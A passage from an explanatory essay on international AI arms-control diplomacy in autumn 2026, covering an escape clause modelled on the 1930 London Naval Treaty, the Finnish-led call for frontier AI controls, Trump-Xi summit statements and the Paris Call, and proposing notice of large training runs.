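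Countries outside the agreement create another reason to leave. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their limits on warships if construction by an outsider threatened their security. A country that did so had to notify the other two, which could then build more in proportion. A clause like this is safer than full withdrawal because members can respond to a new competitor without giving up every limit. In an AI agreement, the clause would need a high standard of proof, or members could use any impressive model from an outsider as an excuse to exceed their limits.

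### Where diplomacy stands

The official texts of autumn 2026 contain no promise to limit AI research. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission were the first to sign *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland's office published on 21 September. The United States and China were not among them. The text calls for compulsory testing before companies release models, common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. It does not propose requiring anyone to stop at that point, but such an institution could later provide the inspectors that a research agreement would need.

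Trump received Xi in Washington three days later. That morning Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to People's Daily Online's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both governments' official accounts. The American account announces a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese account mentions preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. Lonergan points out that these measures include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain innovation,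 so they are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. On 29 September Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because doing so would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead.

On 9 November the French presidency published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and lists verification among its urgent priorities. But its aim is to protect societies "while enabling research", which is closer to the opposite of a research ban.

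Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump told NBC they both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to suppress the technology. Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. The Chinese state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), says Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for human control, but mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. Human control of weapons is a worthwhile aim, but it would not stop a laboratory from inventing better training methods.

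The two presidents expect to meet once more in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their easiest next step would be to use the incident channel agreed in September to also give each other notice of very large training runs. Neither country would have to give up any research, and each could compare the other's notices with what its own intelligence services see.
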